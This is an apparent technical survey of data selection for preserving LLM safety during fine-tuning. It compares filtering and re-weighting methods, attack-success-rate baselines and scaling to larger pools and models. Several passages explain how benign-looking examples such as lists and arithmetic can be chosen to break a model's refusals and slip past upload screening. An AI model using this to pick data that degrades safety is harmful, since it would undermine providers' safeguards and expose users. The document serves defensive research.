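# Safety-focused data selection on larger datasets and different models

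## What safety-focused data selection does, and what it means for a gain to scale

Safety-focused data selection methods change which examples a language model trains on, or how much each example counts, to make the model less likely to help with harmful requests. Researchers have tried most of these methods on datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples and on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Commercial training runs use far more data and far larger models, so anyone who wants to use a published method in one has to judge whether its benefit will persist at that scale.

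In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge there, including knowledge of harmful things. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with responses, and each update makes the given response more probable. Safety alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests, usually through fine-tuning on refusals and through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of responses as the training signal. Companies and researchers often fine-tune the aligned model again for a particular task or customer. The backbone is the model they start from, whether only pretrained or already aligned, and the candidate pool is the dataset available for the fine-tuning run.

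### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can undo part of a model's alignment even when the data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, where they trained two aligned chat models for a single pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage. Training on ten openly harmful examples did far more, raising the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. This kind of measure is called an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful test requests that the model answers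 harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. The "attack" may simply be a plain question.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Guo and colleagues trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, both of which Qi and colleagues had found make the damage worse, so these results don't show that newer models are more fragile. Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disturbs a thin pathway, late in the network, that turns recognition into refusal. When they started one damaged model's answers with a fixed apology, its ASR fell from 59.6% to 2.1%.

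Some training examples damage safety more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, picked the 100 Alpaca examples that most resembled known harmful ones in the model's internal representations. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on them gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 71.0%, against 13.0% for 100 random examples. The selected examples looked harmless, and many were lists or arithmetic problems. A safety-degrading example is one that makes an aligned model less safe, whether or not it looks harmful. Screening for offensive content will mostly miss the harmless-looking ones. As *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out, innocuous data can therefore be used to attack a closed model even if its provider checks uploads for harmful text.

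Whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe, and by how much, depends on the languages and safety benchmark used. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of models across three families and nine languages, and similar harmless data affected safety differently depending on the languages of training and testing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama-8B model fine-tuned on school maths problems became much less harmful than before on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

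### Four operations on one pool

In an invented pool of ten harmless examples, numbers 1 to 6 come from a general collection: a summary, a translation, a letter, a bulleted list of party ideas (number 4), a poem and an explanation of photosynthesis. Numbers 7 to 10 come from a maths collection, and number 9 is a bare unit conversion. A selector, which is whatever gives each example its score or weight, rates 4 and 9 as the most likely to degrade safety. It may have compared the pool with a reference set, a small set of examples known to be safe or unsafe.

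| Operation | Change to the pool | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop 4 and 9 | Eight examples |
| Re-weighting by example | Give 4 and 9 a weight of 0.2 and the rest 1 | Ten examples, two of them with little effect |
| Re-weighting by source | Give all the maths a weight of 0.5 and the rest 1 | Ten examples; 7, 8 and 10 lose influence along with 9, and 4 keeps all of its own |
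| Mixing in safety examples | Add two harmful requests with refusals | Twelve examples, with 4 and 9 still among them |
| Reordering | Put 4 and 9 first | The same ten examples |

Filtering here keeps 80% of the pool, a share called the keep ratio. In *DataShield* (2026), a filtering method, fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the lowest risk scores made models safer than the instruct models they started from. Methods can also combine operations, which is one reason people confuse them. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) re-weights the data by learning a weight for every example, then filters it by keeping only the examples with the highest weights.

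Unlike the other methods, mixing doesn't require anyone to find the bad examples. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 refusal examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was about 20% to 22% instead of 31.8%, still well above its original 5.5%. Researchers have studied reordering the least, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calls ordering by difficulty "underexplored" for this purpose. Researchers who study filtering tend to treat order as noise. For instance, the derivation in *GradShield* (2026) averages over all possible orders of the examples.

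### Measuring a gain

The obvious way to test a filter is to train one model on everything and another on the filtered data, and compare. But the filtered run differs from the full run in two ways at once, since it has different data and less of it, and less fine-tuning can preserve safety whatever the data are. A fair comparison needs a matched random baseline: a model trained on a random subset of the same size, for the same number of steps. The safety gain is then

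safety gain = ASR(random subset) − ASR(selected subset)

in percentage points, and the naive comparison splits into two parts:

ASR(all data) − ASR(selected subset) = [ASR(all data) − ASR(random subset)] + safety gain

The bracketed term is the gain that random selection would have achieved, and it can be most of the total gain or even exceed it. He et al. also trained on the 100 examples that their gradient method ranked as safest. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would move the model's parameters. For Dolly, the result was 17.5%, which is much better than the 44.8% from the full dataset but worse than the 8.2% from 100 random Dolly examples.

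The table compares these results with those in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). That study removed 20% of Tulu 3, an instruction dataset of 939,343 examples, and included a control with a random 20% removed. The differences are calculated from the published averages.

| Target model and pool | All data | Random subset | Selected subset | Fall against all data | Safety gain |
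|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 34.6 | 13.0 | 3.8 | 30.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 44.8 | 8.2 | 17.5 | 27.3 | −9.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tulu 3 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Olmo 2 1B, Tulu 3 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The Llama-2 rows use plain harmful requests, while the Tulu 3 rows use GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to each request, so the two groups are not comparable. He and colleagues also trained the full datasets for one pass in batches of 128 and the subsets for five passes in batches of 20, so their bracket mixes the effect of the amount of data with that of the training settings. The Dolly averages are also noisy, with standard deviations over five runs of 12.0 points for the selected subsets and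 5.0 for the random ones. I would not read the −9.3 as proof that the ranking backfires, but it does show that comparing with the full dataset can make a useless filter look excellent.

A fixed correction can't replace the baseline, because the effect of using less data depends on the training method. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. With full fine-tuning, it reached 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000, so the smaller dataset gave no protection.

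A low ASR can also result from damage to a model's general abilities. After full fine-tuning on those 5,000 examples, the same model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model in that state may fail to give harmful help because it fails at most things. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also lowers ASR. A safety gain therefore means little without capability and over-refusal scores.

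### Three directions of scale

Saying that a gain scales can mean that it holds with a larger candidate pool, a larger target model (the model that trains on the selected data), or a target model from another family. People tend to confuse these, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A larger pool at the same keep ratio means more training data and usually a longer run, and the LoRA figures above show how far that alone can move the baseline. The pool may also include kinds of data that the selector has not ranked before. With nearly a million examples, Tulu 3 is a serious test of dataset size, but it is only a modest test of model size because Reddy and colleagues trained nothing above 8 billion parameters on it.

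The gain shrinks from 9.7 points for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 2.7 for the one with 8 billion, but the larger model's random baseline was also much lower. As a fraction of that baseline, the reduction is 24% for the small model and 28% for the large one. On the other attack tested, ActorBreaker, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, the gain was 3.6 points for the small model and 6.0 for the large one, a difference well within the noise of three training runs each. Whether the gain shrank, held or grew with model size therefore depends on the unit and the attack. The two models also belong to different Llama releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

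Model family seems to matter even at similar sizes. With the same pool and filter, the gain on GCG was 15.0 points for Qwen, 9.7 for Llama and 6.7 for Olmo. The scoring model, which can differ from the target model, was a small Qwen. The filter may work best on models from the scoring model's own family, but results from one small model per family are only weak evidence for this.

### Should a gain carry over?

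One expectation is that safe data are safe for every model. If the damage comes from a property of the text, such as answering at once and in a fixed format, then any model that refuses by opening with an apology should be vulnerable to it. He et al. have some direct evidence for this. When they rewrote the answers in a random set of 100 examples as lists, changing little else, the ASR after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Selector transfer is the use of one model's scores to choose another model's data. Shen et al. expect it to work from a small model to a large one, which would save most of the computation. The Tulu 3 results also support this, since selecting data with scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model lowered the ASR of all four target models.

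The opposite expectation is that the harm an example does depends on the model that trains on it. Many selectors use a model's gradients or internal representations, which differ between models. The same applies to safety examples. According to *DataRx* (2026), refusals of prompts that a model already refuses mostly reinforce its existing behavior, while examples that expose its weak spots teach it more, and weak spots differ between models. He and colleagues' transfer test fits this expectation at least as well as the other. They chose 100 examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained four models on them. The harm carried over to the other three models but was smaller on each. ASR was higher than with random data by 58 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 43 on the 13-billion-parameter version, 31 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B.

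Reddy and colleagues found a sharper failure in a different experiment, on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They tested whether gradient similarity to those harmful answers could distinguish the insecure training examples from secure ones, where a score of 0.5 is chance. A Mistral model scored 0.865 with its own harmful answers as the reference set and 0.832 with a Qwen model's. The Qwen model scored 0.604 with its own answers but 0.247 with Mistral's, which means that with Mistral's answers it tended to rank secure examples above insecure ones. They argue that the link between insecure code and harmful answers is more indirect than the one their filter relies on, and so more likely to be specific to a model. This seems plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

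Both expectations assume that particular examples cause the harm, which Guo and colleagues doubt. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the ASR rose from 6.2% to 52.7%. This was 23.5 points lower than with random examples (76.2%), but the model was still unsafe. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary drift during fine-tuning is enough to break refusals, and that the choice of data only affects how badly. I think this conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. As they describe it, their ranking compares each example only with harmful data. He and colleagues had already found that the "safest" Alpaca examples under such a ranking gave an ASR of 53.1%, which fell to 3.8% when the ranking also took safe responses into account. However, a second ranking method that Guo and colleagues tried did no better, and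 for one version of the model it did worse than random selection (70.6% against 63.4%). If they are right about drift, a gain could carry over fully to a larger model and still leave that model unsafe.

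## Learning a weight for every example

If particular examples make a model less safe, a developer can try to learn a weight for each example. SEAL, a method from Shen and colleagues, searches for the weights that leave a model safest after training on the weighted pool, and then filters the pool. Later methods build on SEAL or are compared with it, so its assumptions matter beyond its own results.

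### The two-level search

SEAL needs an aligned model, a candidate pool of N examples and a reference set of safe ones. It works with the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given response: the negative log-probability of each token, averaged over the response. Every pool example j gets one adjustable number, ω_j, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights that are positive and add up to one:

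p_j = exp(ω_j) / Σ_i exp(ω_i)

The inner level of the search trains the model on the weighted pool. The outer level adjusts the weights so that the trained model has the lowest possible loss on the reference set. With θ for the trainable parameters, ℓ_j for the loss on pool example j and L_safe for the average loss on the reference set, SEAL looks for

the ω that minimises L_safe(θ*(ω)), where θ*(ω) is the θ that minimises Σ_j p_j ℓ_j(θ)

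Solving this directly would mean training the model to completion after every change in the weights. Shen and colleagues instead fold the inner level into a single objective as a penalty (leaving out constant factors):

minimise over ω and θ: (1 − γ) L_safe(θ) + γ [ Σ_j p_j ℓ_j(θ) − min over θ′ of Σ_j p_j ℓ_j(θ′) ]

The bracket measures how much worse the current model fits the weighted pool than the best possible model would. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more accurately the penalty approximates the inner level.

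Estimating the minimum inside the bracket takes a second, auxiliary model. At each step, the main model trains on a safe example and a pool example, with the pool example scaled by its weight, while the auxiliary model trains on the weighted pool example alone. The selector then changes by

ω ← ω − α [ ℓ_j(main model) − ℓ_j(auxiliary model) ] ∇p_j

where α is a step size and ∇p_j is the direction that raises the example's weight. The auxiliary loss shows how well a model can fit the example when the safe data play no part. If the main model fits it worse, learning the safe data has probably interfered with learning this example, and its weight falls. A negative gap raises the weight. Once the weights are final, SEAL ranks the pool, keeps the top share and fine-tunes the aligned model on that.

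The selector is therefore a list of numbers tied to one pool. It can't score an example that was not in the pool, so a developer who adds data has to train it again, and each pass takes longer as the pool grows. Training a selector with a 3.8-billion-parameter model took 20 hours on four GPUs, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole pool took 16 hours.

### When the model cannot fit the whole pool

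A second language model takes up a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues also offer a version without it, which they used in their experiments. It assumes that some setting of the parameters would bring the loss on every pool example close to zero at once. The auxiliary loss then drops out, and the update uses the main model's loss alone. Three examples with invented losses show what this changes:

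| Pool example | Main model's loss | Auxiliary model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on training a dog to attack people | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| An unusual poem | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| A unit conversion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The full version lowers the weight of the dog advice relative to the other two examples. The memory-saving version lowers the poem's weight most and favours the unit conversion, although neither conflicts with the safe data. The memory-saving version can't distinguish an example that conflicts with the safe data from one that is hard to predict.

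The assumption is slightly stronger than it needs to be. Averaged over the pool, the memory-saving update lowers ω_j in proportion to

p_j (ℓ_j − ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. If the best attainable loss were the same for every example, it would cancel out of this difference, whatever its size. But in a varied pool it won't be the same, because a poem has many plausible next words and a unit conversion has few. The resulting preference for predictable answers might even work against safety, since He and colleagues found many arithmetic problems and lists among the most damaging Alpaca examples.

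Shen and colleagues justify the assumption for models with far more trainable parameters than pool examples, and give full fine-tuning as the intended case. However, they trained their Llama and Merlinite models with LoRA, which left 6.9 million trainable parameters on Llama-3-8B, or about 62 for each of the 112,000 examples in their pool. If the responses averaged 200 tokens, the model would have to memorise 22 million tokens, about three per trainable parameter. With a pool the size of Tulu 3, it would have seven parameters per example and 27 tokens per parameter. A larger backbone helps less than its size suggests, because at a fixed rank (the setting that controls the size of LoRA's added matrices) the number of LoRA parameters grows more slowly than the model.

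The training schedule moved the method further from its original objective. In the Llama-3 experiment, γ started at 0 and rose by 0.03 per epoch (one pass through the data) for three epochs, so it stayed far below 1 and the main model learned almost entirely from the reference set. SEAL's weights therefore mostly reflect how predictable each response is to a model that has just trained on safe data. That score can be useful, but it is simpler than you would expect from the two-level objective.

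### What SEAL achieved

The main experiments used a pool of 90,000 general instructions from SlimOrca, a dataset of GPT-4 answers, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The reference set was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples. SEAL and the random baseline each kept 80% of the pool.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full pool. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the tested model, so 50 means no difference. The test prompts came from HEx-PHI (the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used), from Anthropic's HH dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from SlimOrca. Each cell gives the win rate with random selection first, then with SEAL.

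| Target model and pool | HEx-PHI | HH | SlimOrca | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed pool | 56.3 → 69.3 | 50.8 → 60.2 | 50.8 → 53.9 | 8.5 |
| Merlinite-7B, mixed pool | 50.0 → 61.5 | 60.0 → 76.7 | 55.0 → 55.8 | 9.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed pool | 55.5 → 54.5 | 54.2 → 62.2 | 41.3 → 49.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, benign pool | 53.5 → 52.6 | 50.2 → 52.0 | 48.8 → 49.8 | 0.7 |

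On the two larger models with the mixed pool, SEAL clearly beat random selection on harmful requests. On Pythia it didn't, and most of the average gain came from the other two tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that more capable models learn better selectors, but the comparison can't show this. Merlinite's selector came from Phi-3-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters. Pythia also differed in that the researchers had to align it themselves and trained all of its parameters.

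The benign pool matters more for anyone whose data contain few openly harmful examples. It had 49,900 examples from OpenOrca, and SEAL kept 90% of them. The average gain was under one point, and on harmful requests SEAL did slightly worse than random selection. With the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which suggests that SEAL made no measurable difference there. The reference set may partly explain this result. It came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and Qi and colleagues found that ordinary Alpaca weakens refusals.

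The mixed pool was also a fairly easy test. Its harmless part and the reference set both came from SlimOrca, while the unsafe part came from elsewhere, so a selector could do well by recognising the source. The 20% cut also suited the pool, since it removed 22,400 examples, almost exactly the number of unsafe ones. Even so, the ranking was not purely about safety. The three low-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print for Llama-3-8B are the advice on attack dogs, a condescending answer about an English village, and a correct sentence about the headquarters of the European University Association.

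A win rate also can't be converted into a safety gain. GPT-4 may choose one refusal over another for its wording, and a model can win most comparisons while still answering many harmful requests.

### Weight concentration

Even a selector that ranks examples well at first can put most of its weight on a few of them. The memory-saving version of SEAL encourages this because, for a fixed model, its objective is a weighted average of losses, which is smallest when all the weight is on the example with the lowest loss. Only the limited length of training prevents this.

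*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how concentrated the weights are on SEAL's Orca pool, using a Llama-3.1 model. It compares SEAL with the paper's own variant, S-BDS, which adds a term that rewards evenly spread weights. The table converts the paper's figures to a pool of 112,000 examples. A group's relative weight is its average weight divided by the average over the whole pool.

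| Examples, ranked by weight | Number | SEAL: share of weight | SEAL: relative weight | S-BDS: share of weight | S-BDS: relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,120 | 14.4% | 14.4 | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| Next 4% | 4,480 | 27.8% | 6.9 | 9.9% | 2.5 |
| Next 15% | 16,800 | 22.0% | 1.5 | 23.1% | 1.5 |
| Bottom 80% | 89,600 | 35.8% | 0.45 | 63.4% | 0.79 |

With SEAL, the top 5% of examples hold 42% of the weight. The effective sample size (ESS) summarises such a distribution in one number, the number of equally weighted examples that would be just as concentrated:

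ESS = 1 / Σ_j p_j²

If all 112,000 examples have the same weight, the ESS is 112,000. If 1,000 of them share the weight equally and the rest have none, it is 1,000. For anything in between, it equals the pool size divided by the average squared relative weight. For SEAL, the four groups give an average of

0.01 × 14.4² + 0.04 × 6.9² + 0.15 × 1.5² + 0.80 × 0.45² ≈ 4.5

and 112,000 / 4.5 is about 25,000. The true value is a little lower, because weights also vary within each group. Shi and colleagues report 20.6% of the pool for SEAL, which is about 23,100 examples, and 78.3% for S-BDS, or about 87,600.

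They also report normalised entropy, which is 1 when all weights are equal. SEAL scores 0.933, which looks almost even, but entropy is logarithmic and becomes less sensitive to uneven weights as the pool grows. ESS is therefore more informative for a large pool.

A low ESS doesn't necessarily make a filter worse. SEAL uses the weights only to rank examples, and very uneven weights can still rank them correctly. Shi and colleagues argue that the ranking becomes unreliable once most weights are close to zero. The update formula supports this, because each change to an example's weight is proportional to its current weight. If an example loses weight early, perhaps by chance, its weight barely changes afterward. At a keep ratio of 80%, the cutoff falls among these low-weight examples.

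S-BDS counters the concentration by adding λ Σ_j p_j log p_j to the objective, where λ sets the strength of the term. For a fixed model, the best weights are then

p_j ∝ exp(−γ ℓ_j / λ)

which is flatter for a larger λ but puts the examples in the same order for any λ. Any improvement in the ranking must therefore come from the course of training, during which more examples keep enough weight to move and to influence the model.

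### Does spreading the weights improve safety?

Shi and colleagues tested this on answers to patients' questions. Their pool of 25,000 examples combined 20,000 responses that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to be safer with 5,000 original responses that had high risk scores. The reference set was another 25,000 rewritten responses, which clinicians had checked. Each selection method kept 80% of the pool.

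GPT-4 graded the trained models on PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 questions from patients. The safe rate is the percentage of answers GPT-4 judged safe. The health score measures the quality of answers in a separate set of medical conversations.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Llama-3.1-8B: health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate | Qwen3-8B: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
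| Random 80% | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
| S-BDS | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

Compared with random selection, S-BDS reduced unsafe answers by 6.4 percentage points on Llama and 3.9 on Qwen. SEAL reduced them by 1.8 and 0.9 points. Neither method reduced the health score, which reflects medical quality.

The lead over SEAL is less secure than it looks in the table. It is 22 of the 466 answers on Llama and 14 on Qwen, or roughly 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors if the two models' answers are treated as independent samples. Shi and colleagues used a single random seed. They also had clinicians check 480 answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 88.8%. This is good agreement, but the remaining disagreement is larger than the lead on either model. A real effect is more likely because both models improved.

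Their full recipe also shows that unfiltered data can dilute the filter's effect. They combined the selected examples with the reference set and mixed the result with 50,000 unscreened medical examples, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Llama's safe rate was 74.7% with the safety-oriented data alone, 55.6% when half of the training examples came from the unscreened set, and 38.0% when all of them did. The health score was highest with the even mixture.

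These results don't establish how concentration changes with pool size. The ESS of S-BDS was 78.3% on the Orca pool and 91.4% on the much smaller medical pool, but the pools also differ in subject and in how much harmful material they contain. In theory, the formula for the best S-BDS weights gives the same ESS, as a share of the pool, at any size if the spread of losses stays the same. Checking this would require training selectors on nested samples of one pool, for instance 25,000, 100,000 and a million examples, and measuring both ESS and safety at each size. The numerical comparison of SEAL's and S-BDS's concentration comes from the Orca pool, while the safety comparison comes from the medical pool, so the link between concentration and safety is still an inference. S-BDS also keeps the near-zero-loss assumption, again with LoRA.

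### One weight per data source

One way to avoid learning a million weights is to give every example from the same source the same weight. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-level search much like SEAL's, but with one weight per dataset. It keeps the auxiliary model, so it doesn't rely on the near-zero-loss assumption, and it saves memory by updating only one block of each model's parameters at a time.

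This let them learn weights with Qwen-2.5-32B, a much larger model than any in the SEAL or S-BDS experiments. The learned weights gave 87.1% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 78.1% for equal weights. They also used weights from Llama-3-8B to train Llama-3-70B, whose score on a conversation benchmark rose from 7.85 to 8.05 out of 10. But Pan and colleagues did not evaluate safety, and they warn that optimising a single loss may neglect it.

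The 18 sources for the conversation experiments hold 4.2 million examples, but the search used 3,000 from each, or 54,000 in total, and the final training used 10,000. This is sensible for a huge pool because a source's weight can be estimated from a sample, but the method never examined about 99% of the examples.

Source weights can also concentrate on a few sources. For Qwen-2-7B, one source received 94.5% of the weight, which makes the effective number of sources about 1.1 out of 18. For Llama-3-8B, the effective number was about 1.8, and a different source had the largest weight. Gemma-2-9B's three largest weights went to Portuguese, Korean and Italian versions of Alpaca, which Pan and colleagues had included as irrelevant data. In the maths experiments, where every source was useful, the weights were close to even.

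For safety, the main drawback of source weights is that they give good and bad examples from the same dataset the same weight. They suit a pool in which a few datasets cause most of the harm, but they can do little about safety-degrading examples scattered through an otherwise useful dataset, which is the problem SEAL was designed to address.

### Weights from whole distributions

Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), the method in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), still gives each example its own weight but learns the weights without training a language model. It represents every example as a point, using the aligned model's internal representation of the prompt and response. The optimal transport distance between two weighted sets of points is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the weight moved times the distance it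 travels. SOT chooses the pool's weights w to

minimise (1 − λ) OT(pool weighted by w, safe set) − λ OT(pool weighted by w, harmful set)

The first term pulls the weighted pool towards 50 safe examples from the task, and the second pushes it away from 5,000 harmful ones. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two, and the experiments used 0.5. SOT then keeps the top 80% and also uses the weights during fine-tuning.

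The pools had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 red-teaming prompts that each model answered harmfully, in the order random selection / SEAL / SOT.

| Target model | SlimOrca | AGNews | MetaMathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 / 36.1 / 19.7 | 23.9 / 28.8 / 5.4 | 39.9 / 29.5 / 3.3 | 48.2 / 39.2 / 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 / 65.1 / 16.6 | 64.4 / 65.9 / 23.9 | 67.1 / 29.9 / 21.3 | 66.5 / 65.4 / 23.1 |
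| Gemma-3-4B | 67.4 / 69.4 / 27.5 | 67.7 / 69.5 / 13.3 | 68.3 / 69.1 / 29.4 | 67.2 / 67.5 / 11.9 |

These are attack success rates with a matched random baseline, so the differences are safety gains. SOT's gains range from 16 to 55 points. On a fourth model, Llama-3-8B, SOT also lowered the attack success rate on SlimOrca, from 23.8% with the whole pool to 9.3%.

SEAL beat random selection in only four of the twelve comparisons, but it had just 50 safe examples here, while Shen and colleagues gave it 112,000. The result is better evidence that SEAL needs a large reference set than of how it performs with one. SOT also had the advantage of using the 5,000 harmful examples, which SEAL could not use.

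The harmful examples in the pool came from the same red-teaming collection as the test prompts, and they look quite unlike news articles or maths problems. DSIR, a much simpler method that compares short word sequences with those in the safe set, did nearly as well as SOT on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B (7.6% against 7.4%) and selected the data in five seconds. On the medical pool, where safe and unsafe answers differ more subtly, DSIR was no better than random selection for safety, and SOT has not yet been tested on data of that kind.

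SOT learned the weights in about 11 minutes. It ran 250 rounds and drew 200 pool examples in each, so it drew each example ten times on average. With the same settings, it would never draw most of the examples in a pool of 112,000. Keeping the average at ten draws would take about four hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of draws, which is still manageable.

The safe set may be harder to scale. When the researchers replaced the 50 task-specific examples with general safe ones, the harmful answer rate for Llama-3.1-8B on SlimOrca rose from 19.7% to 54.3%, above the 42.6% from training on the whole pool. A large instruction dataset covers many tasks, so 50 examples could represent only a few of them, and SOT might then remove harmless examples from the rest.

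## Scoring examples by gradients and activations in large datasets

SEAL learns its weights for one particular pool, so adding data means learning them again. Other methods score each example separately with a model whose parameters stay fixed. The compute they need grows only in proportion to the size of the pool, and a developer can score new data without rescoring the old. The score comes either from the example's gradient or from activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes a text.

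### What a gradient reveals

The text of an example shows what it is about, while its gradient shows what training on it would change. Suppose a model takes one small training step on example z with learning rate η. To a first approximation, its loss on another example z′ falls by

η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss and the angle brackets are a dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If z′ is a harmful answer, a positive product means that training on z makes that answer more probable, whatever z is about.

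He and colleagues found such an overlap in harmless data. Average similarity to harmful examples was 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for school maths problems, but about −0.04 for random samples. The differences are small but consistent, since the random averages varied by only about 0.003 between samples. One likely reason for the overlap is that both a harmless list and a set of harmful instructions teach the model to begin its answer with "1." instead of an apology. He and colleagues therefore computed gradients on only the first ten tokens of each response. They also scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, because the raw gradients favoured short responses.

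Similarity to harmful examples is a poor score by itself, because two examples can have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to safety. He and colleagues' solution was to use two anchors. They took ten harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one, and averaged the gradients of each group. The score is

s(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩ = ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩

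Both anchors contain the same requests, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, such as the subject. In an invented two-dimensional example, the first dimension could represent crime as a topic and the second answering rather than refusing, with g_harm equal to (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe equal to (0.8, −0.6).

| Invented example | Gradient | Score with the harmful anchor only | Score with both anchors |
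|---|---|---|---|
| List of party ideas | (0, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Summary of a burglary trial | (0.7, 0) | 0.56 | 0 |

The harmful anchor alone ranks the trial summary as more dangerous because of its topic. With both anchors, the list comes first.

Adding the second anchor corrected a reversed ranking of Dolly. With the harmful anchor alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 4.9% after training on the 100 highest-scoring examples and 47.9% after training on the 100 lowest-scoring ones. With both anchors, the figures were 53.3% and 17.5%.

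The score is sensitive to the choice of anchors, though. When He and colleagues used five harmful examples instead of ten, the ASR from the top-ranked data fell from 54.8% to 17.1%. Replacing requests about illegal activities with hate speech lowered the ASR from 66.5% to 40.2% on Alpaca.

The score is also harder to justify for larger training runs, because it approximates the effect of a single step from the starting model. He and colleagues' runs on 100 examples had only 25 steps, but a run on a large dataset has thousands, and by the end the gradients may be quite different from those at the start. Batch size matters too. The 100 top-ranked maths problems did much less damage in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20. He and colleagues attribute this to small batches being closer to the one-example steps that the score assumes. However, for a fixed number of passes, larger batches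 also mean fewer steps, which could account for some of the difference.

### Measuring compliance in activations

Activations take less computation than gradients because they don't require a backward pass. He et al. tried a simple version that compared the model's final internal state for each example with its states for harmful ones. It did slightly better than gradients on Alpaca (71.0% against 66.5%) and worse on Dolly (31.8% against 53.3%). On GSM8K, it ranked examples in the wrong order, with an ASR of 18.3% for the 100 it rated most harmful and 47.3% for the 100 it rated safest. The gradient score ordered the same dataset correctly, with 53.4% for the top, 41.0% for a random selection and 19.4% for the bottom.

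*DataShield* replaces overall similarity with movement along one direction, which is meant to represent compliance. The method starts from 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. At layer l of the network, h_l(x, y) is the average activation over the tokens of response y to prompt x. The compliance direction is

v_l = mean of h_l(x, harmful answer) − mean of h_l(x, refusal)

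As with the two anchors, using the same prompts on both sides removes much of the effect of the subject.

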